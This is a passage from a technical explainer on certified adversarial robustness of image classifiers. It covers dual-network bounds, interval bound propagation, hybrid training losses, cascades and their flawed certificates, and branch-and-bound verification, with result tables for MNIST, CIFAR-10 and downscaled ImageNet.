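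Wong and Kolter saw the same effect in their trained MNIST network, where only a small share of the neurons in each layer was unstable. They also solved the linear program exactly and compared its minimum with J. The two values were close for the robustly trained network, but much further apart for random and ordinarily trained ones.

Training can get stuck, depending on the random initial weights. Every MNIST run that failed at ε = 0.1 succeeded when this budget started at 0.05 and rose steadily to 0.1 over the first 50 of 100 epochs.

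### The first certified networks

Wong and Kolter tested the method on four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), a set of smartphone sensor readings labelled with the wearer's activity, and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For the images they used a network with two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the picture, followed by a hidden layer of 100 neurons. The activity network had one hidden layer of 500 neurons.

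| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity | 0.05 | standard | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| Human activity | 0.05 | robust | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
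| SVHN | 0.01 | standard | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | robust | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The paper's table gives a certified error of 40.67% for SVHN, but its text gives 42.09%. In every row of the table, the guaranteed error of the robust network is far below the error that PGD caused on the standard one. The only other guaranteed error for MNIST at the time was 35%, from concurrent work on a method restricted to two-layer networks.

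Robust training made the networks less accurate on unaltered inputs. Clean error on Fashion-MNIST more than doubled. A further experiment on the activity data, with ε raised to 1, showed an extreme case of this loss. The clean error, the error under a simple gradient attack and the certified error were all 81.80%, which is what one would expect from a network that gives every input the same answer and is therefore perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

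Training was also slow. The MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics card, which Wong and Kolter estimated was 100 to 1,000 times as long as normal training.

### Dual layers for residual networks

The original formulas apply only to networks in which each layer takes input only from the layer directly before it. Many image classifiers are residual networks, or ResNets, in which skip connections carry values past several layers and add them back later. Wong and colleagues extended the method to these networks by deriving the bound one operation at a time.

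Each operation has a dual layer, which consists of a rule for passing ν backwards and an amount to subtract from the bound. Linear operations and ReLUs keep their rules from the original dual network. The dual of a skip connection runs backwards, so if a block computes z + Wz, its dual computes ν + Wᵀν.

J for the whole network is the sum of these amounts and the terms for the image and the perturbation. Software can compute J for any network built from known operations, much as it computes a gradient from the derivative of each step.

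Each dual layer is based on the convex conjugate of a function, f*(y) = max over x of (xᵀy − f(x)). The layer needs only an upper bound on its operation's conjugate, and a tighter upper bound makes J tighter. The linear rule is exact, so it does not loosen J.

The method also covers batch normalisation, a common step that rescales and shifts a layer's values. Wong and colleagues found that it can help training converge but weakens the bound. It centres the ReLUs' inputs near zero, where the ReLUs are most likely to be unstable.

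### Random projections

Wong and colleagues estimate ‖ν̂₁‖₁ from a few dozen random passes instead of computing it exactly, which takes one pass for every input value. They use a technique that Li, Hastie and Church (2007), in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l₁*, had analysed for compressing large tables of data.

The technique relies on the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but produces extreme values far more often than the normal distribution. To estimate the ℓ1 norm of a vector v, the technique computes the dot product v·r, where r is a vector of independent standard Cauchy values. This product follows a Cauchy distribution scaled by ‖v‖₁. The absolute value of a standard Cauchy variable has median 1, so |v·r| has median ‖v‖₁. The estimate is the median of |v·r| over several random draws of r.

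For example, v = (3, −4) has an ℓ1 norm of 7. Suppose the random vectors are (0.5, −1.4), (−2.0, 0.3), (0.2, 0.9), (1.1, 6.0) and (−0.4, 1.2). Their dot products with v have absolute values of 7.1, 7.2, 3.0, 20.7 and 6.0. The median is 7.1, but the average is 8.8 because one extreme draw pulls it up. More draws would not make the average converge, because a Cauchy variable has no finite mean.

The dual network is linear, so the algorithm can get the product ν̂₁·r by passing a random vector r through it, without computing the entries of ν̂₁. For the chord term Σ ℓ[ν]₊, the algorithm also uses the fact that the positive entries of any vector a add up to ½(Σ|aᵢ| + Σaᵢ). The Cauchy method estimates Σ|aᵢ|, and one extra pass gives Σaᵢ.

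In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at roughly 50,000 hidden units, while the projections handled 4.2 million in under a second. Most experiments used 50 random vectors. On MNIST, 10 were enough for comparable test error, and an epoch then took less than a minute.

An estimate can be too low, which would make J too high and could produce a false certificate. This does no harm during training, which only requires a direction in which to improve the network. For the final certificates, the verifier can compute the bound exactly, which takes less memory than during training because there are no gradients to store. When even that is impractical, Wong and colleagues describe a different estimator, based on the geometric mean, whose bound holds with a chosen high probability.

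### Results on CIFAR-10

These changes allowed Wong and colleagues to train a ResNet with 107,496 hidden units on CIFAR-10, about 17 times as many as in their small network for that dataset. Each epoch took 28 minutes, so all 60 took about 28 hours. The table gives the results for single networks trained with random projections.

| Dataset and ε (ℓ∞) | Network | Clean error | Certified robust error |
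|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 1.37% | 4.99% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 38.91% | 52.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 31.28% | 46.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ResNet | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 72.24% | 79.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 80.56% | 83.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet | 71.33% | 78.22% |

At 2/255 this was a big advance, since the best previous guarantee was at most 80% error. At the usual budget of 8/255 the networks were barely usable. The ResNet got 71% of unaltered images wrong, while an adversarially trained network of the time got 53% wrong under attack.

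The certified error of a network trained this way is high mainly because the network itself is not robust, rather than because the bound is loose. Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact solver on a ResNet trained this way for perturbations of up to 8/255, with a certified error of 78.5%. They found that the true robust error was between 77.3% and 77.6%, so the bound was only about one percentage point too high.

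### Over-regularisation

Wong and colleagues blame the term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁, which the bound subtracts from every margin. In a network with one hidden layer, ν̂₁ is the product of the two weight matrices, with the ReLU fractions in between. Training can reduce this term by shrinking weights, so the term acts as a regulariser, a penalty that favours simpler networks. A penalty on absolute values tends to push small weights to exactly zero. In Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, some filters in both convolutional layers were all zeros.

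A linear classifier shows how this happens. Suppose 100 input features each favour the correct class by 0.02 and each have weight 1, which gives a margin of 2. An attacker who can shift every feature by 8/255, or about 0.031, can reduce the margin by 3.1, to −1.1. With all the weights at zero, the margin would be 0, so the robust loss is lower without these features, even though together they classify unaltered inputs well.

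In the linear case, the penalty equals the most an attacker can reduce the margin. In a deep network, the bound overestimates this reduction. In the toy network, for example, it subtracts 2.25 from the original margin, while the worst real perturbation reduces it by only 2. Training on the bound can therefore also remove features that the network could have used safely.

Counts of inactive neurons fit this account. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same design and 4,804 ReLUs each. In the network trained on the polytope bound, an average of 3,130 ReLUs were provably off for every perturbation the threat model allows, compared with 875 in the adversarially trained network. The penalty also grows with ε, which may be why the large CIFAR-10 network did better than the small one at 2/255 but worse at 8/255.

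Larger networks did not solve the problem. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2020) used a different family of bounds to train networks of up to 100 layers, but could verify only about 20% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026) still used a seven-layer network for the same dataset and budgets.

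Changing the training objective helped more. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) adds penalties that favour networks on which the relaxation is tight. On a small MNIST network trained with the exact bound, the penalties cut certified error at ε = 0.1 by a relative 18%, but the gain almost vanished with random projections. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) proposes phasing out the linear relaxation during training and finishing with plain interval bounds.

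### Cascades

Wong and colleagues' own remedy was a cascade, a sequence of several networks. They train one network, remove the training images it can certify, train a second on the rest, and so on. A new image goes through the networks in the same order and gets its label from the first one that can certify its own prediction. If none can, the cascade returns the last network's prediction without a certificate.

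The reported certified error for the CIFAR-10 ResNet fell from 46.1% to 36.4% at ε = 2/255, and from 78.2% to 71.0% at ε = 8/255. The best MNIST cascade had a certified error of 3.1% at ε = 0.1.

Clean error usually rose. At 2/255, it went from 31.7% to 35.9%. An early network may label an image correctly but fail to certify it. The image then passes to later networks, which were trained only on images that earlier networks could not certify, and these may certify a wrong label. If no network certifies the image, the last network's label is used, and that network was trained on the narrowest set of examples. Clean and certified error therefore end up close together. For the small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, both were 39.35%.

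The cascade's certificates are invalid. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that a cascade can change its answer within the certified budget even if every network in it has a sound verifier. Suppose the first network can't certify an image x, and the second certifies it as "cat". The second network must then also answer "cat" for every permitted alteration of x. But the first network may certify one of those altered images as "dog", and the cascade then answers "dog" without running the second network.

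Mangal and colleagues built an attack that searches for such images and ran it on the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released. At ε = 0.1, the attack reduced one MNIST cascade from a claimed certified accuracy of 96.3% to an accuracy of 11.2%, although the best single network in the cascade had a valid certified accuracy of 95.5%. The drop was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the large cascade fell from a claimed 64.9% to 58.2% at ε = 2/255. This is still above the 52.7% certified accuracy of its best single network, though a stronger attack might lower it further.

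They did not test the ResNet cascade behind the 36.4% figure, because the released version contained only one network. Their proof also applies to the cascade, so neither 36.4% nor 71.0% is a valid certified error. The valid results are 46.1% and 78.2%, from the single ResNets.

Mangal and colleagues also describe a sound way to combine networks by voting. The vote certifies a label only if the certified votes for it outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one other label. For example, three networks might each certify a different half of 100 test images. If the halves overlap so that two networks certify each of 75 images, the vote certifies 75%. The researchers found such gains hard to achieve on real datasets, because the networks have to succeed on different images and still overlap enough that two of them outvote the one that fails to certify an image.

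## Why do looser interval bounds often train better certified networks?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds a network's outputs with much less computation than the convex outer polytope. It gives every neuron a lower and an upper bound, computing each layer's bounds from the previous layer's. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. IBP bounds are usually far looser than the polytope's, yet training on them often produces networks with higher certified accuracy.

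### Interval bound propagation

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe a layer's intervals by their centres μ and radii r. At the input, the centre is the image x and every radius is ε. A layer with weights W and constants b then gives

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W|r

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it turns an interval from ℓ to u into one from max(0, ℓ) to max(0, u).

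In the toy network from the earlier sections, each hidden neuron's input ranges from −1 to 3, so its ReLU output lies between 0 and 3. That interval has centre 1.5 and radius 1.5. The margin is the first neuron's output minus the second's, plus 2.5, so its centre is 2.5 and its radius is 3. The lower bound is therefore −0.5, so IBP fails to certify the input. The polytope bound was 0.25, and the true minimum is 0.5.

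The margin could be −0.5 only if the first neuron output 0 while the second output 3. But the second neuron outputs 3 only at the input (2, −1), where the first outputs 1. Intervals don't record such dependencies between neurons. Mirman and colleagues warn that in networks as deep as an 18-layer ResNet, the resulting errors can grow exponentially until the numbers overflow. Li and colleagues rank intervals as the loosest of the linear relaxations. Intervals also need the least computation, which for each layer grows with the square of the layer's width instead of the cube.

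Gowal and colleagues avoid one source of looseness by subtracting the rival class's weights from the correct class's before bounding the margin. Suppose a neuron outputs between 0 and 3, the correct class's score is twice that output, and the rival's score equals it. Bounding the two scores separately gives a margin of at least 0 − 3 = −3. Subtracting the weights first gives a margin equal to the neuron's output, which is at least 0.

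### Training on intervals

Gowal and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of two losses:

L = κ × (loss on the unaltered image) + (1 − κ) × (loss with every margin at its IBP lower bound)

The weight κ falls from 1 to ½, while ε rises slowly from 0 to its target. At ε = 0, the intervals have no width and the two losses are equal. The researchers found that increasing ε gradually was necessary. They also found that a target above the test budget can help, and their best MNIST network for ε = 0.1 was trained at 0.2. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) warns that training is sensitive to these schedules and that finding a good one for a new dataset can take extensive experiments.

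On a small MNIST network, one epoch took 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with the polytope bound using 50 random projections. The table compares IBP with the polytope method of Wong and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues trained both sets of networks and checked them with the same exact solver, counting an image as vulnerable if the solver ran out of time.

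| Dataset and ε (ℓ∞) | Clean error, polytope | Certified robust error, polytope | Clean error, IBP | Certified robust error, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.01% | 1.06% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 3.22% | 7.27% | 1.66% | 4.48% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 13.52% | 26.92% | 1.66% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 36.01% | 49.96% | 29.84% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.03% | 79.21% | 50.51% | 67.96% |

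IBP's advantage grows with the size of the perturbation. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP and the polytope method tie, and the ResNet that Wong and colleagues trained themselves did better than either, with a verified error of 46.11%. Network size may explain some of IBP's lead elsewhere, because Gowal and colleagues could not scale the polytope method to the largest of their three networks, which had 230,000 hidden units.

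IBP also made it possible to train a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Its certified robust error at ε = 1/255 was 93.87%. This is poor, but a classifier that always gave the same answer would have an error of 99.9%, and no earlier method had certified any robustness on ImageNet under ℓ∞ perturbations.

CROWN-IBP, the method from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, combines the two kinds of bound, using IBP for the ranges of the hidden neurons and a CROWN backward pass for the final margins. During training, the weight on this tighter bound falls from 1 to 0, leaving only IBP. The combination improves certified accuracy on some datasets. In results collected by De Palma (2026) in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, CROWN-IBP has a certified accuracy of 8.73% on downscaled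 ImageNet, compared with 6.13% for IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, its certified accuracy is 32.59%, below IBP's 34.97%.

### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues compared five relaxations under the same conditions. They first measured how tight each one was on a normally trained MNIST network, using the area under its curve of certified accuracy against ε. Then they trained a small convolutional network with each relaxation and certified it with the same relaxation at ε = 0.3.

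| Relaxation | Tightness on an ordinary network | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the switch to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox relaxation uses intervals only for unstable neurons and keeps exact equations for everything else. IBP came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. The exception was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where CROWN-IBP without the switch won by 41.1% to 40.4%.

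hBox's bounds are always at least as tight as IBP's, so if IBP certifies a network on a given image, hBox does too. With a perfect training procedure, IBP's looser bounds would therefore have no advantage. In practice, training with hBox gives worse results, so gradient descent must be finding worse weights when it follows the tighter bound.

### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the bounds, which they call continuity and sensitivity.

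A bound is discontinuous if a tiny change in a weight can make it jump. For example, a neuron might receive x + w, where the input x is between −1 and 1, and the output might be ReLU(x + w) + 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible output is 1, and IBP gives exactly this bound. CROWN also gives 1 while w is negative. Once w passes zero, CROWN's rule for choosing the lower line switches from slope 0 to slope 1, and the bound drops from 1 to 0. The gradient is zero just before the jump, so gradient descent can't use it to avoid the drop.

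Wong and Kolter's bound has no jumps, because the slope of its lines changes smoothly as a neuron becomes stable. In this example it equals (1 + w²)/2, which is curved, whereas IBP's bound is made of straight pieces. Sensitivity measures how complicated such curves can get. When the first layer's weights move a distance δ along the gradient, each bound is a ratio of two polynomials in δ, and the sensitivity is the highest degree they can reach. For IBP and hBox it is 1. For CROWN and for Wong and Kolter's bound, it can reach 60,000 in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such a loss can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

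IBP is the only one of the five relaxations that is neither discontinuous nor sensitive. But these two properties don't predict how the other four rank. CROWN-IBP without the switch has both problems, yet it beat Wong and Kolter's continuous bound in all six comparisons. Its sensitivity is lower, at up to about 20,000 in the same example, so how severe each problem is probably matters too.

Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of jumps more directly by loosening IBP, widening every interval before each ReLU. In one version the widening was constant. In the others it varied in jumps but never exceeded that constant, so the bounds were tighter. With a widening of up to 1.5, the constant version reached 77.3% certified accuracy on MNIST. The version with the fewest jumps reached 79.6%, and the one with the most reached 11.3%, about what a network scores by labelling every digit a 1. Tighter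 bounds helped until there were too many jumps. The researchers also tried to repair relaxations tighter than IBP, but fixing one property often damaged another, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should make tight bounds competitive. Balauca, Müller and colleagues tried this with Gaussian loss smoothing, cited by De Palma, which replaces the loss with its average over small random changes to the weights. In the example above, about half of the random changes around w = 0 land on each side of the jump, so the averaged bound slopes down gradually and its gradient gives a direction for reducing it. Estimating the average requires evaluating the bound several times, and each evaluation already takes a lot of computation. The leading methods for ReLU networks in 2026 still train with IBP.

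### How training makes the intervals tight

The centre-and-radius formulas partly explain why such a loose bound can certify anything after training. If every neuron between two layers of weights stays on, the true radius of the output is |W₂W₁|r, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|r. The two are equal when all the paths from an input value to an output push that output in the same direction, and IBP is loose when the paths partly cancel.

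In the toy network, x₁ raises both hidden neurons, and its two effects on the margin cancel, but IBP treats both as reducing the margin. Stabilising the neurons by adding 1 to each neuron's input made the polytope bound exact, but it lowers the IBP bound from −0.5 to −1.5. Removing the cancellation makes the IBP bound exact. A network with one hidden neuron that receives 2x₂ + 2, and a margin equal to that neuron's output plus 0.5, has the same margin as the stabilised network everywhere in the threat model, and IBP gives its exact minimum, 0.5.

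Training on IBP encourages changes of this kind. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* cites a study by Mao and colleagues in which IBP-based training made interval bounds tighter as they passed through the network, while training without IBP did not. Results from Gowal and colleagues fit this. On their MNIST network for ε = 0.3, IBP alone bounded the robust error at 8.21%, and the exact solver lowered this bound only to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two figures were 68.44% and 67.96%.

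The gap was wider at 2/255, where IBP proved an error of at most 55.88% and the solver at most 49.98%, so many images were robust even though IBP could not prove it. Requiring a network to avoid cancellation also restricts the functions it can learn, and this over-regularisation probably reduces clean accuracy. Newer methods therefore put less weight on IBP during training and rely more on a stronger verifier afterwards.

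### Mixing attacks with bounds

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and IBP training minimises an upper bound. The simplest hybrid, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average:

L = (1 − α) × L_PGD + α × L_IBP

L_PGD is the loss on the adversarial example that a PGD attack finds, and L_IBP is the loss when every margin is set to its IBP lower bound. In the toy network, the worst permitted input has a loss of 0.474, while the IBP margin of −0.5 gives a loss of 0.974. With α = 0.5, the hybrid loss is 0.724.

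MTL-IBP belongs to a family called expressive losses. Each equals the attack loss at α = 0 and the IBP loss at α = 1, and rises continuously in between. CC-IBP, another expressive loss, averages the margins before computing the loss.

SABR, also in this family, applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole threat model. In the toy network, a box of radius 0.2 centred on (1, −0.8) includes the worst input, (1, −1). IBP gives a lower bound of 0.3 on this box, compared with −0.5 on the full one. TAPS splits the network in two and uses IBP for the first part. It then runs an attack inside the resulting intervals to search for the worst input to the second part. The attack underestimates the damage, which partly offsets IBP's overestimate.

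The best mixture depends strongly on the budget. De Palma's MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 used α = 0.5 at 8/255 but 0.004 at 2/255. The SABR boxes were 70% as wide as the threat model's at 8/255 and 1% as wide at 2/255. Reducing the weight on IBP usually raises clean accuracy. Certified accuracy also rises at first, then drops sharply because the verifier can no longer prove that the network is robust.

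A hybrid loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that a network is robust. After training, a complete verifier produces the certificates using branch and bound, a search that splits the problem into easier cases. De Palma allowed it up to ten minutes per image, and verification on the shrunken ImageNet took about 12 days.

The newest hybrids add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that classifies well but is hard to verify. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trains a student network to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one, and adds an IBP loss. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher had 88.67% clean accuracy and 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student had 79.21%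 clean accuracy, 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.08% certified accuracy. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, instead trains the student to match the inputs to the teacher's last layer.

### The best certified results under ℓ∞

The table gives results for ReLU networks trained with IBP or a hybrid, and for SortNet, which works differently.

| Dataset and ε (ℓ∞) | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
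|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet with generated images | 54.75% | 41.78% |
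| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | IBP | 15.96% | 6.13% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.17% | 13.96% |

The shrunken ImageNet is the largest dataset on which these methods have achieved useful certified accuracy. CC-Dist averaged 28.62% clean accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy on it over six training runs.

The hybrids certify about nine percentage points more of CIFAR-10 than plain IBP does at 2/255, but almost no more at 8/255. This is partly because plain IBP has improved. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that retrained the main methods with equal care, found that the older ones had been poorly tuned and that better tuning considerably reduced the advantage of newer algorithms. At 8/255, the IBP network of Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04%, while the benchmark's version certifies 35.28%.

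Better verification would not help much at 8/255 either. AD-CERT's network has 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so a better verifier could certify at most another 0.85% of images. The network itself is much less robust than the best adversarially trained model, which has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget.

SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), is built so that no score can change by more than the largest change to any input value. A margin can therefore fall by at most 2ε, and any image with a larger margin has a certificate without any relaxation. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues trained SortNet on CIFAR-10 plus ten million images generated by a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. The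 extra images raised certified accuracy from 36.50% to 41.78% in otherwise identical training. SortNet does badly on the other benchmarks, with 56.94% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 9.54% on the shrunken ImageNet.

Most of these figures are probably a little optimistic. De Palma tuned the training settings on the same images used for evaluation, and notes that earlier work did the same. Each certificate is still valid, but the share of new images that a network can certify may be lower.

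### What intervals can and cannot prove

In principle, IBP could do far better than this. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Baader and colleagues that networks certified with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The theorem shows that good weights exist, but training may never find them.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved two negative results about interval analysis in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. The first is that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This is compatible with the earlier theorem, which allows a small approximation error that a specification may rule out.

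For any radius α below 1, the second result gives a set of points, spaced 2 apart, that no network with one hidden layer can classify with an interval proof at radius α. The points are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, and the number needed grows at most in proportion to 1/α. This limit does not hold for deeper networks, though the first one does.

Even the tighter relaxations that bound several neurons jointly are incomplete for general ReLU networks, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2026) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*.

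## How close can convex relaxations come to the exact answer?

Suppose the constant in the toy network changes from 2.5 to 2.1. The true minimum margin falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which is still positive, so the input is still robust. But the linear program's minimum falls from 0.25 to −0.15, so the triangle relaxation can no longer certify the input. A different choice of slopes won't help, because −0.15 is the best bound that the triangles allow. A verifier can instead split the problem into easier parts, use a tighter relaxation, or do both, as the strongest verifiers do.

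### Branch and bound

The error comes from the second neuron. At the input (1, −1) its chord allows an output of 2.25, while the real ReLU outputs 2. Splitting the permitted inputs by the sign of h₂ removes the chord:

- If h₂ ≥ 0, the second ReLU outputs exactly h₂. The first outputs at least h₁, so the margin is at least h₁ − h₂ + 2.1 = 2x₂ + 2.1, which is never below 0.1.
- If h₂ ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs 0. The first outputs at least 0, so the margin is at least 2.1.

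Every permitted input falls into one of the two cases, so the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere, which is the true minimum.

This is one step of branch and bound, the search that most exact verifiers use. The verifier first computes a lower bound for the whole problem and stops if that bound is positive. Otherwise it picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off. It discards every subproblem whose bound is positive and splits the others again. If an attack finds a real adversarial example, the search ends. Once a subproblem has no unstable neurons, the network is linear on it and the linear program is exact. The search therefore always reaches an answer if it has enough time.

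How much a split raises the bound depends on which neuron the verifier splits. Splitting the toy problem on h₁ leaves the bound at −0.15 in both halves, because the linear program reaches its minimum at (1, −1), where h₁ is 0. This input belongs to both halves, and the first neuron's relaxed output there is already correct. Verifiers use heuristics to estimate which split will raise the bound most.

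### The worst case

With k unstable neurons, branch and bound may have to examine up to 2ᵏ subproblems. A link to 3-SAT helps explain why exact verification is NP-complete. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. A neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven.

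*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks built from such formulas. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden neurons, some of which detect inputs other than 0 and 1. Checking whether any input produces a certain output then determines whether the formula can be satisfied. A fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore also quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in the class NP. Known exact methods can take exponential time, but nobody has proved that every exact method must.

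Some networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. When researchers first verified these networks, queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs answered all 186 queries within a limit of about two minutes per query.

### The single-neuron barrier

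A verifier needs fewer splits when its relaxation is tighter, so researchers wanted to know how much tighter the fast bounds could become. Salman and colleagues put the linear relaxations known at the time, including Wong and Kolter's bound, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, into one framework. These methods all replace each activation function separately with a convex region, using only the range of that neuron's input. They differ in which region they use and in how close they get to the best bound that region allows.

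For a ReLU, the smallest such region is the triangle. No method in the framework can therefore give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses a triangle for every unstable neuron and computes every neuron's range by solving the same kind of program. This limit is called the single-neuron barrier. Salman and colleagues also proved that taking the dual of the original non-convex problem, without relaxing it first, gives the same bound.

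Their experiments, which took 22 CPU-years, showed that the fast bounds were already close to this limit. Solving the relaxation exactly raised the certified ℓ∞ radius only slightly above Wong and Kolter's, while the smallest perturbation that PGD found was consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius. Weak attacks could explain part of that gap. But on networks small enough for an exact solver, the relaxation also closed little of the gap between the certified error and the true error. Better algorithms for the same relaxation would therefore have improved the bounds only slightly.

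### Tighter inequalities for one neuron

The triangle for the second toy neuron depends only on h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and ignores which values of x₁ and x₂ produced it. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derived the smallest convex region for a ReLU in terms of its separate inputs, when each input has its own lower and upper bound. For the second toy neuron, their formula replaces the chord with two upper bounds on the output r₂:

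r₂ ≤ x₁ + ½(1 − x₂)

r₂ ≤ ½x₁ + (1 − x₂)

The chord, ¾(x₁ − x₂ + 1), is the average of these two bounds, so together they are at least as tight. At (1, −1) the first gives r₂ ≤ 2, the true ReLU output. The linear program's minimum rises from −0.15 to the true minimum of 0.1 without any splitting. The relaxation still handles one neuron at a time, but it gets past the barrier because it uses more information than the range of h₂.

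The difficulty is the number of inequalities. A neuron with two inputs needs at most two to bound it from above, but one with ten inputs can need 1,260, and one with a hundred can need more than 10³⁰. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues avoid listing them all. For any proposed solution, their algorithm finds the inequality that the solution violates most and adds only that one. This search takes time proportional to the number of inputs. They also built a fast version that, like CROWN, passes bounds backwards through the network. It certified more images than solving the triangle relaxation exactly.

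The convex region for a neuron is the smallest possible only if the neuron's inputs can vary independently. Pixels can vary independently under an ℓ∞ attack, but neurons in a hidden layer all depend on the same image, so the relaxation is still somewhat inexact in deeper layers.

### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations add inequalities that involve the outputs of two or more neurons. In the toy network, the second ReLU's output never exceeds the first's by more than 2. Adding the constraint r₂ − r₁ ≤ 2 to the linear program raises its minimum to 0.1. The triangles can't express this constraint because each describes only one neuron's output.

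Finding multi-neuron constraints for every neuron takes a lot of computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute them for only a few neurons. They select these neurons with the heuristics that branch and bound uses to choose splits, because those are already meant to find where single-neuron bounds are too loose. They added the method to Marabou, an established verifier. On fully connected MNIST networks, Marabou solved 49% more queries with the method than without it, and its running time fell by 17%.

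Mao and colleagues proved that multi-neuron relaxations are incomplete. Whatever finite limit a method sets on how many neurons and layers it relaxes together, some networks have a true minimum that its bound can't reach, even if the method finds the tightest possible convex region for those neurons and layers. A multi-neuron relaxation can still be exact on a particular network, as it is on the toy network.

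The same paper proves that there are two ways to make multi-neuron relaxations complete. The first is to add carefully designed ReLU neurons to the network. The number needed grows only polynomially, but this doesn't work for single-neuron relaxations. The second is to divide the input region into convex pieces and bound each piece separately. This also works for single-neuron relaxations, but they need more pieces in the worst case.

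### Inside a complete verifier

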